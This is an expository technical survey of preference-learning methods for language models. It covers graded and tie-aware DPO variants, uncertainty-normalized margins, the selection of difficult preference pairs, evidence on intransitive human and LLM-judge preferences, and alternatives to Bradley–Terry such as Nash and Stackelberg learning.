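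In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public preference datasets, annotators grade how much better the winning response is, with a strength k of 1, 2 or 3. The MMPO method turns this grade into a soft label. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, implemented it by treating the three grades as preference probabilities of 90%, 98.8% and 99.9%. At their β of 0.05, the optimal margins are 44, 88 and 132. These finite targets aren't necessarily good ones, and with an eight-billion-parameter model, MMPO won only 46% of comparisons against ordinary DPO.

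Annotators can also say that neither answer is better. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended Bradley–Terry with a threshold η that a difference must exceed before the judge notices it. In terms of the trained margin,

P(A wins) = σ(βΔ − η), P(B wins) = σ(−βΔ − η),

and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If η is 1 and the scores are equal, each answer wins 27% of the time and 46% of judgments are ties. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of whatever the judge reported. For a tie it is lowest at Δ = 0, so ties pull the policy back toward the reference's ratio. DPO has no place for this information, and developers usually drop the ties. Khorasani and colleagues removed 22% of the HelpSteer2 training records and 6% of the HelpSteer3 records for this reason.

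The same kind of model can handle graded judgments by placing a boundary between each grade and the next. Suppose a judge says "slightly better" when the perceived difference lies between 1 and 3. A score gap of 2 fits one such judgment best, because a larger gap would make "much better" more likely. The fitted gap can still grow without limit only for the top grade, which has no upper boundary.

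### Offsets and reward-model gaps

Most methods that use graded labels don't fit the full model. They subtract an offset from the score difference instead:

−log σ(βΔ − m),

where m is larger for stronger preferences. The developers of Llama 2 used margin scores in their 2023 reward models, as *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) recounts, and ODPO, short for DPO with an offset, applies the idea to policies. In Khorasani and colleagues' version, m is 0.75k. A pair then has to reach a margin of 15, 30 or 45, depending on its grade, before its loss falls to the value that an ordinary DPO pair has at the start of training. The loss goes on falling after that. An offset therefore asks more of strong preferences but puts no limit on any of them, which makes it nearly the opposite of IPO.

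Offsets are useful only if the grades are informative. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 by setting aside one annotator's judgment of each pair and keeping the cases in which all the others agreed on the winner. The remaining annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when the others' average grade was low and 100% of the time when it was high. This suggests that the grades do carry information, but the test can't show whether the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, or whether a high grade reflects a large difference in quality or a prompt that is easy to judge.

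If a dataset has no grades, a reward model can supply estimates. Rho first trains a reward model on the preference data and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the weight

w(h) = σ(a·h) / σ(h),

where h is the reward model's gap between winner and loser, and the factor a is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. With many judgments per pair and a correct reward model, the optimum for a small gap is a·h/β. The policy therefore exaggerates close preferences, and the aim is for it to play down the obvious ones.

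The second effect is much weaker than the first. To keep training stable, Rho sets the weight to 1 whenever a label strongly contradicts the reward model. With these weights, the margin at the DPO optimum for a large gap falls by at most (log 2)/β. For a gap of 4 with a = 0.5 and β = 0.1, it falls from 40 to 39, whereas halving the gap would reduce it to 20. If a pair has only one label, the weight changes how fast the margin grows but not its final value. The experimental results are consistent with this: on a summarization task with a seven-billion-parameter model, Rho's method beat the strongest baseline by about 5 percentage points at ordinary sampling settings, and most of the gain came from amplifying close pairs.

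That baseline, β-DPO, leaves the loss unchanged and adjusts β for each batch according to the batch's average trained margin. Rho objects that one batch can mix close and obvious pairs, and that the formula can produce a negative β. The method seems sensitive to its setting. In Khorasani and colleagues' reproduction, it won 58% of comparisons against DPO with a small model on HelpSteer2. With a larger model on HelpSteer3, it won only 9%, and its answers were more than twice as long. They hadn't retuned it for the larger model.

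### Separating strength from noise

A fixed offset treats a grade of 2 the same way on every prompt, although some prompts are harder to judge than others. Khorasani and colleagues add a noise scale c for each prompt. Their method, uncertainty-normalized margin DPO, comes in two versions that put the offset in different places:

advantage-only: −log σ(βΔ/c − m),

whole-residual: −log σ((βΔ − m)/c).

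For a pair of strength 2 with m = 2 and β = 0.05, the loss in the whole-residual version reaches log 2 at a margin of 40 on every prompt, and c determines only how steeply the loss changes around that point. In the advantage-only version, that margin is 20 if c is 0.5 and 80 if c is 2, so noisier prompts need larger margins. The whole-residual version treats the grade as a difference in quality, while the advantage-only version treats it as a difference relative to the noise.

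Choices alone can't separate the noise from the size of the score gaps, but known offsets can because they supply a fixed unit. The paper proves that the whole-residual scores for a prompt determine c and all the compared gaps if and only if no assignment of numbers to the answers makes every offset equal the difference between the numbers of the two answers compared.

For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. If the offsets are 1, 1 and 2, giving A, B and C the values 2, 1 and 0 reproduces the offsets as differences, so c stays undetermined. If all three offsets are 1, no such values exist, and c can be determined. The true score gaps must satisfy (A−B) + (B−C) − (A−C) = 0, so combining the three whole-residual scores in the same way cancels the gaps and leaves −1/c. Two judgments of the same pair with different grades also determine c, but one judgment never does.

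Real datasets almost never meet this condition. Excluding records that compare an answer with itself, it holds for none of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training data and for 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. The theorem also assumes the scores are known, but a dataset contains only labels.

Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate c by pooling information across prompts. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. They use each policy to compute trained margins for the group left out of its training. A small network learns to predict c from the prompt, with values limited to between 0.5 and 2. It assigns larger values where these margins tend to fall short of the offsets. The researchers then train the final policy with c fixed. Noisy annotators can cause a shortfall, but so can a difficult task or a poor auxiliary policy,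 and the researchers don't claim to recover the annotators' noise.

Length can also distort the estimate, since log-probabilities add up over tokens. The strongest version of the method divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On HelpSteer3, a reward model compared each policy's answers with ordinary DPO's on 800 prompts. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, GPT-4.1 compared the policies' answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, with a correction for length. SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and uses no reference policy.

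| Method | HelpSteer3 wins against DPO | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 16.4% |
| Offset only | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Advantage-only | 53.3% | 15.8% |
| Whole-residual | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| SimPO | 58.9% | 15.3% |
| Length-normalized, c = 1 everywhere | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Length-normalized whole-residual | 65.3% | 21.6% |

Learning the scale c made a clear difference with length normalization, and in a direct comparison on HelpSteer3 the policy with learned scales beat its constant-scale counterpart 57.7% of the time. Without length normalization, learning c added little to a plain offset. It is still unclear where the offset is best placed. With a smaller model, the whole-residual version did better on one set of prompts and the advantage-only version did better on another.

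All the main results come from one random seed, so the confidence intervals cover variation between test prompts but not between training runs. The method also requires substantial extra computation. For the 8B model, the auxiliary policies took 1,133 updates in total and the final policy took 150. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for comparisons at equal total computation. DPO might close part of the gap if it were given several times as much training or its settings were retuned.

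### Do close or difficult pairs harm training?

The theory gives a reason to distrust pairs on which judges are almost evenly split. If 55% of judges prefer one answer, a single judge's label will contradict the majority 45% of the time, and even a label that matches the majority overstates the preference. But such a pair can contain the only evidence about some subtle feature, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether to keep these pairs.

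Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that leaving out the most difficult preference pairs raised win rates across four models and two datasets. They trained DPO models on half of a dataset and measured the loss on the other half, calling a pair difficult if its loss was high. Models of several sizes learned to rank the pairs in much the same order, so difficulty depends not only on the particular training run. Presenting the pairs from easy to difficult had much less effect than leaving the difficult ones out.

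Wrong labels don't seem to be the main cause, because flipping the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs didn't help. Gao and colleagues conclude that these pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they found that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a three-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Flipping the labels would also fail to help if many of the pairs were nearly even, since a firm label on an even pair is misleading in either direction.

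Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used an existing DPO model to compute βΔ for every pair, then trained a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest values. On AlpacaEval, this model matched or beat one trained on the full data for all four datasets. That comparison overstates the benefit of the selection method, because a random 10% also beat the full data on one dataset. The method beat random selection by about one percentage point on each dataset.

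Their explanation is that DPO's update weight, βσ(−βΔ), is larger for pairs with smaller margins. But the margins used to select pairs come from another model. The model being trained starts with Δ = 0 on every pair, so all the weights are equal at first. A low margin can also be negative, which means that the selecting model scores the rejected response higher than the preferred one, so the selected 10% may include many mislabeled pairs.

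Different definitions of difficulty explain some of the conflicting results in this area. Huang, Wu and colleagues found in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) that gaps from a reward model and gaps from a policy's own probabilities often give contradictory assessments of the same pair, and *Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between them. Huang and colleagues prefer pairs for which the reward model's gap is large and the policy's is still small, because the policy still has a clear preference to learn from them.

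This can't reconcile Gao and colleagues with Qi and colleagues, however, because their measures are nearly the same. The DPO loss is high exactly when βΔ is low. The studies differ in the model used for measuring, the model being trained and the amount of data. Gao and colleagues removed up to half of a dataset, while Qi and colleagues kept a tenth. When Qi and colleagues limited Gao and colleagues' method to 10% of the data, it did no better than random selection on any of the four datasets. The model may have little left to learn from the very easiest pairs. Nobody has yet run both selection methods with the same models and the same number of pairs.

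The harm may also depend on the loss function. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the difference between the two answers' ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Groups with larger differences produced better models. They then used DPO on most of the dataset and finished with supervised training on the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. With Llama-3-8B, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for DPO on the whole dataset. This makes sense if both answers in a close pair are good, because the preferred answer is then worth imitating but there is little reason to make the other less likely.

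The benefit depended on the cutoff between easier and harder pairs. Moving about a quarter of the pairs to supervised training reduced the win rate to 6.5%, and moving half reduced it to 3.8%, about the level before any preference training. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a model as judge, the best version did worse than plain DPO (16.6% against 20.4%). Pang and colleagues found that adding the supervised stage improved the length-corrected score compared with stopping after the easier pairs. But that stage always came last and tended to shorten the answers, so ending with supervised training on easy pairs might have had a similar effect.

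## Do annotators' preferences form cycles?

Bradley–Terry and DPO give each answer a single score, so they can't represent a judge with intransitive preferences, such as one who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Labels can form a cycle even when every judge has a clear ranking. A judge may make a mistake, or majority votes may form a cycle when judges rank the answers differently. A researcher who finds cyclic labels has to rule out both explanations before concluding that any one person has cyclic preferences.

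Mistakes alone produce many cycles. Suppose a judge ranks A above B above C but names the wrong winner with probability e, independently for each pair. A cycle appears if the judge errs only on A and C, or on both of the other pairs but not on A and C. The probability is

e(1−e)² + e²(1−e) = e(1−e).

If a judge errs on each comparison with probability e, the chance that three answers form a cycle is e(1−e). This is 9% for an error rate of 10%, and 25% for a judge who tosses a coin. It is half the chance that the judge would contradict an earlier choice on seeing the same pair again, which is 2e(1−e). In the repeat test of chatbot answers mentioned earlier, people contradicted themselves 32% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally likely for every pair, 16% of triples would form cycles. The figure would be lower if people rarely confused the best answer with the worst.

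### Tversky's gambles

The psychologist Amos Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed choices that he expected to produce real cycles. He wanted to know whether such cycles could occur reliably, not how common they are. Each of his five gambles offered one payoff or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
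| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the payoff as a number, but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighboring gambles differed by 25 cents in payoff, which was easy to read, and by 1/24 in probability, which was hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability and take the higher payoff, choosing a over b, b over c, and so on. The difference in probability between a and e was obvious, so the same people might choose e over a.

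He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. If two options differ by more than some threshold on the more important dimension, the person chooses by that dimension, and otherwise by the other one. An annotator might put accuracy first but pick the friendlier answer when two answers seem about equally accurate. If A is friendlier but slightly less accurate than B, and B is friendlier but slightly less accurate than C, this annotator may prefer A to B and B to C. But if the combined difference in accuracy between A and C exceeds the threshold, the annotator prefers C to A.

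Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates on the four neighboring pairs and on a against e, showing each pair three times. Eight of them usually took the higher payoff in at least three of the neighboring pairs but chose e over a. Only these eight took part in the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they judged each of the ten pairs 20 times, mixed with other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember. After each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

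One participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but a over e in only 15%. Six of the eight participants had cycles of this kind, all in the predicted direction. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants afterwards, they were almost certain their choices had been transitive.

Fewer students met the screening criterion when Tversky changed the spacing of the gambles. In another group of 36 students, 13 met it with the original gambles, 6 when he doubled the differences in probability, and 8 when he cut the payoff differences to 10 cents.

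### Weak stochastic transitivity

Because people vary from trial to trial, Tversky defined preference by majority: a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity is the condition that, for any three options,

if P(x over y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y over z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x over z) ≥ 1/2.

Bradley–Terry always satisfies it, because two score gaps that aren't negative can't add up to a negative one.

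Tversky's test compares an unrestricted fit to a person's choices, which gives each pair its observed proportion, with a restricted fit, which replaces every proportion that violates weak stochastic transitivity with 1/2. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods. For the participant above, three proportions had to change: a over d (45%), a over e (15%) and b over e (40%). The statistic was 11.8, and the choices between a and e contributed 10.8 of that. Tversky compared it with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives p < 0.01. He rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight participants.

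That was the wrong distribution, because the restricted fit lies on the edge of the region that the condition allows. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne repeated the analysis with a corrected distribution and found only one significant violation. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that more accurate methods have since raised the number to three.

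### Consistent rankings with cyclic majorities

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object to the condition itself. In their example, a professor meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. The classroom changes, so the professor has a different ranking of places A, B and C each day:

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C |
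|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: A, B, C | yes | yes | yes |
| Wednesday: B, C, A | no | yes | no |
| Friday: C, A, B | yes | no | no |
| Share of days | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Over the term, the professor chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although the professor follows a simple ranking each day. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in 1785. Three equally large groups of annotators, each holding one of the professor's three rankings, would produce the same two-thirds majorities.

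If every choice follows some ranking, the proportions must still satisfy the triangle inequality,

p_AB + p_BC − p_AC ≤ 1,

where p_AB is the proportion of choices of A over B. A ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so it contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 to the left side. Any other ranking contributes at most 1, because at least one of the first two terms is zero. The average over any mix of rankings therefore can't exceed 1. The professor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so they satisfy the inequality with nothing to spare. If all three majorities were 70% instead, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, and no mix of rankings could produce them. For up to five options, a mix of rankings fits the proportions exactly when every inequality of this form holds.

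Some preferences satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but break the triangle inequality, so the triangle inequality is not simply the more lenient condition. An example is someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time.

Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one triangle inequality, but Regenwetter and colleagues found a clearly significant violation for only one of them (p = 0.01) and a borderline violation for another (p = 0.05). The participant described above broke six inequalities, but by too little to be significant (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues also analyzed 107 datasets that pool choices from many people, and found four significant violations. The pooled results are weak evidence about individuals, since people with opposite cycles cancel out.

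Their own experiment is more informative. They gave 18 unscreened people three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, one with equal expected values, and one with prizes such as coffees and movie rentals. Each person judged every pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of choices, two broke the triangle inequalities significantly, which is no more than chance would produce at the 5% level. But both came from the same person, as one would expect if a few people do have cycles. In simulations the test detected 77% of violations, but the simulated violations were drawn at random from anywhere outside the permitted region, and mild cycles are harder to detect.

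Passing the test doesn't prove that a person never has cyclic preferences. A person might follow the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A half the time, and rank C above B above A the other half. Then p_AB = p_BC = 1/2 and p_AC = 0, which satisfies every triangle inequality.

Violating the inequality doesn't prove that there is a cycle either. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) gives the example of a person who ranks A above B above C but errs 5% of the time on A–B and B–C and 25% of the time on A–C. The sum is then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. Errors can cause a violation only if they are more frequent on A–C than on the other two pairs combined. That would be strange, because A and C are the farthest apart in the ranking and should be the easiest to distinguish.

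### Evidence for real cycles

Ranyard and colleagues combined Tversky's data with four replications. For 41 of the 90 participants with full data, the choices strongly favored a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity over an unrestricted model. For 27, the choices strongly favored a model that violates the triangle inequality. Thirteen of the 90 had been selected because they seemed prone to cycles. In the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, which had 18 unselected participants, the choices strongly favored the first model for four people and the second for one.

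In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues could also predict from a person's choices in a pretest or a separate condition whether that person would violate weak stochastic transitivity in the main test. Of the 29 people whose earlier choices showed Tversky's pattern, 20 violated it, compared with 5 of the 31 others. Accidental errors would not produce such consistency, though a stable mix of rankings could.

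Tversky's threshold rule rarely explained the choices best. A model in which the higher payoff steadily loses appeal as the gambles get farther apart usually fit better. For the participant described above, the fitted log-odds of choosing the higher payoff are 1.5 for neighboring gambles, 0.6 at two steps, −0.4 at three and −1.4 at four. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for the four steps from a to e, about 1.5 each, would add up to 6.2, so this participant would choose a over e 99.8% of the time, but they actually did so 15% of the time.

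Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to separate preferences from noise. Like the response-time method described earlier, theirs assumes that quick choices reflect strong preferences, so mistakes tend to be slow. They infer that a person prefers x to y if, within every time limit, the person chose x at least as often as y. They applied this test to two earlier experiments with gambles, which had 60 and 30 participants. Among the loops of gambles in which every preference passed the test, an average of 19% were cyclic in one experiment and 14% in the other. They conclude that no model of transitive preferences plus noise can explain these cycles.

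That conclusion depends on the assumption about speed. If the professor in the earlier example took equally long over every choice, the majority choice would lead at every time limit. All three preferences would then pass the test, and the method would detect a real cycle even though the professor was only alternating among three rankings.

The dispute continues. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna reported cycles in 2018 that broke both conditions, and Michael Birnbaum replied that changing preferences combined with errors could explain them. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations in three experiments, using the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommended. Transitivity was much more common when the display made it easier to judge each option as a whole.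 Annotators who form an overall impression of each answer may therefore be less prone to cycles than those who compare answers point by point, but this is a guess that still needs testing on chatbot answers.

Some people's preferences probably do form real cycles when researchers choose options to produce them, but ordinary pairs of chatbot answers are not chosen for that purpose.

### Why preference datasets hide cycles

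A researcher can observe a cycle among three answers only if all three pairs are judged. A dataset with one pair per prompt never meets this condition, and a ranking that places each winner above its loser will always agree with every label. Such a ranking also exists whenever the comparisons form no closed loop, as when four answers are compared only as A–B, B–C and C–D. These datasets would show no cycles even if every annotator had cyclic preferences.

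A researcher could look for cycles between kinds of answers across prompts. Detailed answers might beat short ones, short ones beat humorous ones, and humorous ones beat detailed ones. But such a cycle could come from differences between the prompts, since a joke that suits a request for a birthday toast may not suit a question about taxes.

Labeling all three pairs would show whether the labels form a cycle, but not why. Finding the cause would require the same identified annotators to judge every pair several times, as Tversky's participants did. With anonymous labels, a cycle in the majorities could come from groups of annotators with different rankings, and comparisons often can't identify such groups.

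### Human annotators

Papers on preference training often treat cycles in human preferences as established. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) says that cyclic patterns are often present in human feedback and cites Tversky's gambles in support. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to clean preference data, calls human preferences "often intransitive". Neither supports the claim with a measured rate of cycles among people judging chatbot answers, and such measurements are hard to find.

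*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs datasets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples from UltraFeedback, which has separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The paper creates the cycles by switching criteria from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Annotators who switch criteria this way would produce cycles, but the datasets don't show how many do.

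There is better evidence of inconsistency in general than of cycles. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two datasets of human feedback that annotators' inconsistencies tend to go in particular directions. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The earlier estimate that noise would make 16% of triples cyclic assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, so the true rate from noise could be higher or lower. A measured rate near 16% would not, by itself, be evidence of real cycles.

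### Language models as judges

More measurements exist for language model judges, because researchers can have a model judge every pair as often as they like. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) report very different rates, largely because they count different things.

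| Study | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | prompts on which three answers form a cycle | 4–8% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | the same | 21–23% |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4o | problems with at least one cycle among ten answers | 64% (code), 38% (math) |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | answers that belong to a non-transitive group | 68% |

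Xu and colleagues collected answers to the AlpacaEval instructions from three models at a time and had a judge model compare each pair in both orders, twice per order. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the rate of cycles was highest (8.45%) when the three models were about equally good, as one would expect if noise causes many of the cycles. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. For more than 96% of the instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least one pair depended on which answer came first.

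GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where the order made no difference, so this position bias doesn't explain all of them. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made cycles more frequent. Both judges are several generations old, and newer models may behave differently.

Ten answers form 120 triples, so if cycles occurred independently, a rate of less than 1% per triple would be enough to produce the much higher figure of 64% in the study by Hu and colleagues. The true rate per triple is probably higher, because one wrong verdict can create several cycles. Many of these cycles seem to be mistakes. Hu and colleagues removed cycles by discarding judgments with as little total weight as possible, then used the remaining judgments to select the best answer to each problem. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, this raised the share of correct solutions from 61%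 to 69% on the coding problems, but by less than one point on the math problems.

Yu and colleagues' measure can exaggerate non-transitivity even more. It counts every answer in a group where a chain of verdicts leads from each answer to every other. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly except that the worst beats the best. One verdict out of 21 is wrong and 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic, but all seven answers count as non-transitive. The measure also treats a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order in which the answers are shown. If A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, all three answers count, although a judge with a consistent ranking who can't detect small differences would give the same verdicts.

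Cycles can also disappear when researchers average over prompts. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaged its preferences between each pair of 20 models, and found no cycles among the models. The averages still didn't fit a single set of scores exactly. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the models compared, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If the tie meant equal scores, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. A discrepancy of that size is tolerable in a leaderboard, but preference training uses the verdicts on individual prompts, where the cycles remain.

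## What scoring models do with cyclic preferences

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that A beats B equal the score difference s_A − s_B. Adding up the log-odds around a loop gives

(s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0,

because each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three log-odds are positive and can't add up to zero, so no scores fit. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, apply this test to a cycle in which each majority is two-thirds. Each of the three log-odds is log 2, so the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.1.

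The loop condition also excludes some consistent rankings. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 75% of the time, the log-odds around the loop sum to log 3 + log 3 − log 3, or about 1.1, rather than zero. If the sum is zero around every loop, scores always exist. One answer can have a score of zero, and every other answer's score is then its log-odds against that one.

DPO has the same limit, since βΔ is also a difference between two scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point about annotators who disagree, noting that DPO removes the explicit reward model but adds no theory of "whose preferences count".

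### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A two-thirds of the time each, and compare all three pairs equally often. The best-fitting scores are then equal. At the maximum-likelihood fit, each answer's predicted wins must match its observed wins. A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, so its win rates add up to 1, as do B's and C's. Equal scores predict the same total, 1/2 + 1/2. Because no answer scores higher than another, the optimal policy is the same as the reference policy.

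If the dataset contains only A–B and B–C comparisons, the scores fit it perfectly, with a gap of log 2 in each pair. But the odds multiply along the chain, so the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, at odds of four to one, when the true rate is one third. If the reference policy gives each answer the same probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 chooses A 99.9% of the time, although two-thirds of judges prefer C to A. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that leaving out a different pair can make B or C the winner. The error doesn't show up in the training loss, because the model fits every pair in the dataset.

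With balanced data, the loss does show the misfit. Predicting 50% for a two-thirds preference costs 0.693 per comparison, against 0.637 for the correct prediction. Dong and colleagues prove that cycles force an excess loss of at least the average of

κC²/18

over random triples of answers, where C is the sum of the log-odds around the triple and κ is the smallest value of p(1−p) among its pairs. They draw answers with replacement, so an answer sometimes meets itself, which costs nothing. On that basis the bound for the two-thirds cycle is 0.012, and the actual cost is 0.038.

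A reward model computes its scores from an internal representation, and if that representation can't distinguish A from C, the two must get the same score. In their main result, Dong and colleagues split the excess loss exactly into an embedding loss, caused by the representation's failure to distinguish answers, and an agreement cost, caused by preferences that no score can fit. When A and C look identical, B loses to one of them and beats the other equally often, so the data seem to show a tie and the cycle disappears. The whole excess loss of 0.038 is then embedding loss. If the representation distinguishes all three answers, the same 0.038 is all agreement cost.

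In experiments on artificial data and three real preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone can't explain this. The extra detail in a finer representation can always go unused, so adding detail never raises the best achievable loss. Limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores must account for the rest.

### How likely are majority cycles?

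Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask how often majority votes form a cycle. Unlike Bradley–Terry, they don't require a score to match the percentages, only to rank the majority's choice higher in every pair. If there are no ties, such a score exists exactly when the majority votes contain no cycle.

In this model, every annotator has a strict ranking of all the answers, so no individual has cyclic preferences, and the annotators' rankings are independent. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the general version, the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which each answer has a weight equal to the exponential of its score. The weights must stay within fixed limits.

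With three annotators, three answers and equally likely rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6%. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate triples, whose rankings are independent under these assumptions, so the chance of no cycle is at most (17/18)^10, or 56%. With 300 answers it is at most 0.3%. Liu and colleagues prove that for three or more annotators, the chance of no cycle shrinks at least exponentially as the number of answers grows.

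A cycle among 300 answers may not include the best one. In one example, three answers beat each other in a cycle with majorities of 51% to 54%, while a fourth beats all three. As the number of answers grows, the chance that one answer beats every other falls much more slowly than the chance that there are no cycles. With n answers, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance of such a winner is proportional to 1/√n for three annotators and to 1/n for any even number of annotators. With three annotators and three equally weighted answers, a winner exists 94% of the time.

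These assumptions give little reason to conclude that reward models cannot represent human preferences. Plackett–Luce implies Bradley–Terry for every pair, so a large population of such annotators satisfies the loop condition. The cycles arise only because a few people judge many answers. Fitted scores could describe that population better than the small panel's majority votes do.

The theorem is about a growing number of answers, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. If the weights differ, adding annotators makes cycles rarer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labelers typically rank only a few answers and that training stops before it converges. A cycle that persists in a large population requires something their model leaves out, such as groups whose rankings are rotations of one another. Few studies have measured such cycles in judgments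 of chatbot answers.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method that needs no score, Nash learning from human feedback. It starts from a preference function, which gives the probability that any answer beats any other, and treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy answers the prompt and tries to produce the preferred answer. Leaving aside the KL penalties that developers add in practice, the goal is the policy π with the best result against its toughest opponent π′:

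max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

Suppose the policy in the two-thirds cycle gives A, B and C the probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins a/2 + b/3 + 2c/3 of the time, which is at least one half only if c ≥ b. Winning at least half the time against an opponent that always answers B similarly requires a ≥ c, and against one that always answers C it requires b ≥ a. All three conditions hold only when a = b = c = 1/3. This uniform policy is the Nash equilibrium, and it wins half the time against any opponent. A policy that always answers A wins only a third of the time against one that always answers C.

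The result doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in a dataset, as long as the preference function is correct. But if nobody has compared A with C, the function has to extrapolate to that pair, just as a reward model does.

The equilibrium is less intuitive when the camps differ in size. Pásztor and colleagues calculate an answer's probability as 1 minus twice the share of the camp that ranks it second. The table applies this formula to three camps and adds a column for their own method, explained below.

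| Ranking | Share of annotators | Nash probability of the camp's favorite | Leader's win rate with that favorite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| B, C, A | 35% | 20% | 35% |
| C, A, B | 25% | 30% | 25% |

Liu and colleagues prove that, without KL penalties or ties, the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no answer beats all the others. They present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but varied output doesn't guarantee fair representation. In the table, the answer favored by the second-largest group appears least often.

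### Letting one policy reply to the other

Pásztor and colleagues instead use a Stackelberg game, in which a Leader policy answers first and a Follower policy sees that answer and tries to improve on it. Without KL penalties, the Follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. The Leader's best choice is therefore the answer that loses by the smallest margin, which in the table is A, the favorite of the largest camp.

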